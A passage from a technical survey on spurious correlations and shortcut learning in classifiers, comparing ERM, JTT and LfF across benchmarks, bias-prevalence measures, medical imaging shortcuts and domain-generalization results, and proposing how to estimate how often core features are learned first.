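2 × I(A; Y) / [H(A) + H(Y)],

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Applying the formula to the group shares gives about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues mark only four of the twelve datasets as having spurious correlations, and neither MultiNLI nor CivilComments is among them. They class MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, meaning that one value of the attribute is rare.

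They also trained ERM, JTT and LfF on all twelve without group labels, choosing settings by worst-class accuracy. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Marked as spurious correlation | ERM | JTT | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | 69.1% | +2.1 | +5.9 |
| CelebA | yes | 57.6% | −9.3 | −4.6 |
| MetaShift | yes | 82.1% | +0.5 | −9.8 |
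| CXRMultisite | yes | 50.1% | +7.8 | 0.0 |
| MultiNLI | no | 66.4% | −1.3 | −9.1 |
| CivilComments | no | 63.2% | −12.2 | −21.0 |
| CheXpert | no | 41.7% | +18.7 | −28.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | no | 68.6% | −3.7 | −6.4 |
| MIMICNotes | no | 80.4% | +3.4 | +3.6 |
| NICO++ | no | 35.0% | −4.4 | −6.2 |
| ImageNetBG | no | 76.8% | +0.2 | −6.7 |
| Living17 | no | 27.7% | +0.6 | −1.3 |

JTT's largest gain is on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset that Yang and colleagues do not count as having a spurious correlation. Its classes are unbalanced, and sampling them equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 74.3%, compared with 60.4% for JTT. JTT probably helps there by giving more weight to the rare class. Living17 has the lowest ERM score in the table, but its test images show varieties of animal absent from training, so its low score is not evidence of a shortcut either.

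MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, comes closest to a benign case. It has a spurious correlation, but ERM still reaches 82.1% worst-group accuracy, JTT barely changes that, and LfF lowers it. These results are consistent with models learning the core feature first. But they could also arise if the correlation is weak or if models learn both features over overlapping periods, and Yang and colleagues did not track which feature models learned first.

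Training the same network with and without the correlation isolates the shortcut's contribution more reliably. In the Waterbirds experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, the correlation caused about 18 points of the worst-group shortfall, and the remaining 8 had other causes.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often perform poorly on another, which suggests that the standard benchmarks do not all test the same weakness. They set out three criteria that a benchmark should satisfy to evaluate methods meaningfully, and conclude that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully and that several methods are not robust enough for widespread use.

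The results of Yang and colleagues show the same disagreement. Ranking the 17 methods they ran without group labels gives these positions for JTT and LfF, with 1 as the best:

| Benchmark | JTT | LfF | Rank correlation with Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| CelebA | 17 | 16 | 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 15 | 16 | 0.4 |
| MultiNLI | 8 | 16 | −0.1 |

There are too few methods to distinguish any of these correlations from zero. Differences in the order of learning could contribute to the disagreement, but so could class balance, how rare the shortcut is, or noise between runs. Both methods also do worse without group labels for tuning, so their low rankings are weak evidence of how they would perform with those labels.

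Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. This advice is sensible, but it would be hard to follow for a dataset whose core features are easier to learn than its spurious cues, because none of the popular benchmarks appears to be like that.

### Bias in data that nobody designed

Kuang and colleagues compared the usual benchmarks with datasets whose biases arose naturally. Their measure works on single values of the spurious feature, such as "water background". For a value a of the spurious feature s, and label y,

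magnitude(a) = KL( P(y), P(y | s = a) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold.

With a threshold of 0.1, they report a prevalence of 1 for existing benchmarks. For the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, they report 0.08. For race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset from a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, they report 0.15. Applying their formula to the group shares of three standard datasets gives the other rows of this table:

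| Dataset | Spurious feature | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 1 |
| CelebA | gender | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | race | 0.15 |
| COCO | gender | 0.08 |
| MultiNLI | negation | 0.07 |

In CelebA only the men count, because being male nearly rules out blond hair while being female changes the odds little.

Kuang and colleagues argue that we should expect low prevalence. They prove that both values of a two-valued spurious feature can be strongly biased only if the feature and the label are about equally common. For example, if 2% of photographs contain a skateboard and half contain a man, at most 4% of the photographs with a man can contain a skateboard. Their argument is convincing for rare labels and features, though two natural datasets are too few to estimate a typical prevalence.

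Low prevalence of biased values is a different property from core-first learning. Kuang and colleagues still expect a network to find majority examples easier because of the shortcut. But most examples contain no biased value, so the first network can learn only the core feature from them. It then has low losses on these examples, so LfF gives them little weight when training the second network, even though they are the cleanest source of information about the core feature.

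To test this, they made versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different kinds of bias. The rows with bias give accuracy on minority examples, and the last row gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Digits, ERM | Digits, LfF | Objects, ERM | Objects, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 48.5% | 65.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 85.2% | 58.0% | 55.9% | 47.7% |
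| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.1% | 68.4% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% |

LfF beat ERM only in the first row, which resembles the standard benchmarks. In the last row, colour is uncorrelated with the digit, so LfF's biased network can reduce its loss only by learning the digit. LfF did 24 points worse than ERM there, which supports the prediction that LfF does harm when its first network learns the core feature. This row is an imperfect stand-in for a real core-first dataset, which would still contain a shortcut that the second network might pick up.

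JTT's results on real data roughly follow the prevalence figures. In the same paper, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI.

Kuang and colleagues' remedy is to destroy the core feature before training the biased network, for example by cutting images into patches and shuffling them so that shapes disappear. This raised LfF's accuracy on the unbiased digits to 93.2%. It works because the user knows that shape is the core feature and chooses the transformation accordingly, which supplies the kind of outside information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary. If colour were the core feature, shuffling would leave it intact, and the biased network could still learn it.

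### Medical images

Medical imaging has many documented shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgical markings on skin, and left or right markers on X-rays. Models can also pick up traces of a patient's sex, age or race that people don't notice. This list shows that harmful shortcuts occur in practice, but it doesn't show how often, because researchers publish the shortcuts that caused trouble.

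The best-known example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that recognises the tube instead of the collapse will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) built training sets in which 75% of the collapsed lungs appear with a drain and 75% of the other cases appear without one. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a shortcut that matches the label 75% of the time is learned first only if it is more than twice as strong as the core feature.

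The way the images were selected could make the drain easier to learn than it is in ordinary hospital X-rays. Most of the images had no drain labels, so the researchers used a classifier to label them and kept only images with very high or very low scores. This reduces labelling errors, but it probably also removes X-rays with a faint or partly hidden drain. If a model trained on the selected images learns the shortcut first, this filter may be part of the reason.

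*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts in which noise spread over the whole image became readable in early layers and a small red square in later ones. A drain is localised like the square. If greater depth goes with later learning, as Baldock and colleagues found for ordinary images, a network may learn a drain later than it learns differences between scanners. Whether it learns the disease before either cue would depend on the depth at which the disease becomes readable, which surely varies between diseases.

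### What tests on new domains can tell

Researchers in a separate line of work train classifiers in some settings and test them in others, such as a new hospital or a new style of drawing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with specialised methods on seven such datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best of them. Other researchers found that models that were more accurate in the training setting were usually more accurate in other settings too. These results could mean that harmful shortcuts are rare.

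Later work makes that conclusion doubtful. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases where better accuracy in the training setting went with worse accuracy elsewhere, on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, and on four of five other real datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular test sets don't change the spurious correlation enough to hurt a model that relies on it. Good results on such a test set therefore don't show whether the model learned the core features or the spurious cues first.

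In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched for the largest subset of test examples on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. These subsets made up 6% of a dataset of drawings and photographs, half of CivilComments and 75% of a set of chest X-rays.

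These figures don't measure how much of the data harmful shortcuts affect, because an optimiser picked the examples for producing a negative correlation. The search also doesn't show which feature the models learned first. However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the subsets on models that weren't used to select them, so the pattern is not an artefact of the particular networks used for selection.

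In one of their comparisons, the correlation between the two accuracies was close to zero on the examples that models misclassified most often. These examples therefore seem to be hard for all models, and some of the examples on which shortcuts cause errors seem to fall outside this group. The models were fully trained and made these mistakes on new data, so the result is only indirect evidence about the early training-set mistakes that JTT uses.

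### Vision-language models

Larger pretrained models still rely on harmful shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 distinct spurious patterns from questions about real images and tested 15 vision-language models on them. Even the strongest models of mid-2025 frequently relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns not in those examples, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. Language models show a similar weakness. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a model fine-tuned to tell Spanish code from English prose learned to recognise the language.

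The 124 patterns in SpuriVerse can't show what share of spurious correlations are harmful, because SpuriVerse started from questions that models got wrong. If a model correctly identifies a surfboard with or without the sea behind it, the correlation between surfboards and the sea produces no error and never enters the collection. The 124 patterns could come from a total of 200 spurious correlations, most of them harmful, or from 20,000, of which fewer than 1% would be harmful.

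SpuriVerse also tests only finished models, so it cannot show the order of learning.

### What a fair estimate would need to sample

To estimate how common core-first learning is, researchers would have to start by sampling datasets at random from those people use to train classifiers, before anyone knows how ERM performs on them. Public robustness benchmarks would be a poor source. Datasets from companies and hospitals would be better, though harder to obtain.

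The next stage is to list the spurious correlations in each dataset, including weak and harmless ones. A tool like UNMASK could propose candidates from the data without looking at a model's mistakes. People would then have to decide which ones are truly spurious, because statistics alone can't, as the sentiment words show. A tool that only finds patterns a short program can express would miss cues such as topic or style, so the list would need other sources.

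From that list, researchers would randomly draw pairs of one core and one spurious feature and measure which is learned first, as they would to check a core-first benchmark. They would need to decide beforehand how large a lead counts as "first". They should test each pair with several commonly used models, since BERT and RoBERTa differ on three of ten patterns in MultiNLI. Some pairs would fit none of the three orders, because the network never uses the spurious feature or most examples lack it. These pairs need separate categories.

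A sample of 100 independent pairs would be enough for a useful estimate. If 20 of them were core-first, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%. If none were, the true share would probably be below 3%. Pairs from the same dataset share images, labels and often a network, so 100 pairs from five datasets would provide far less information than 100 pairs from 100 datasets.
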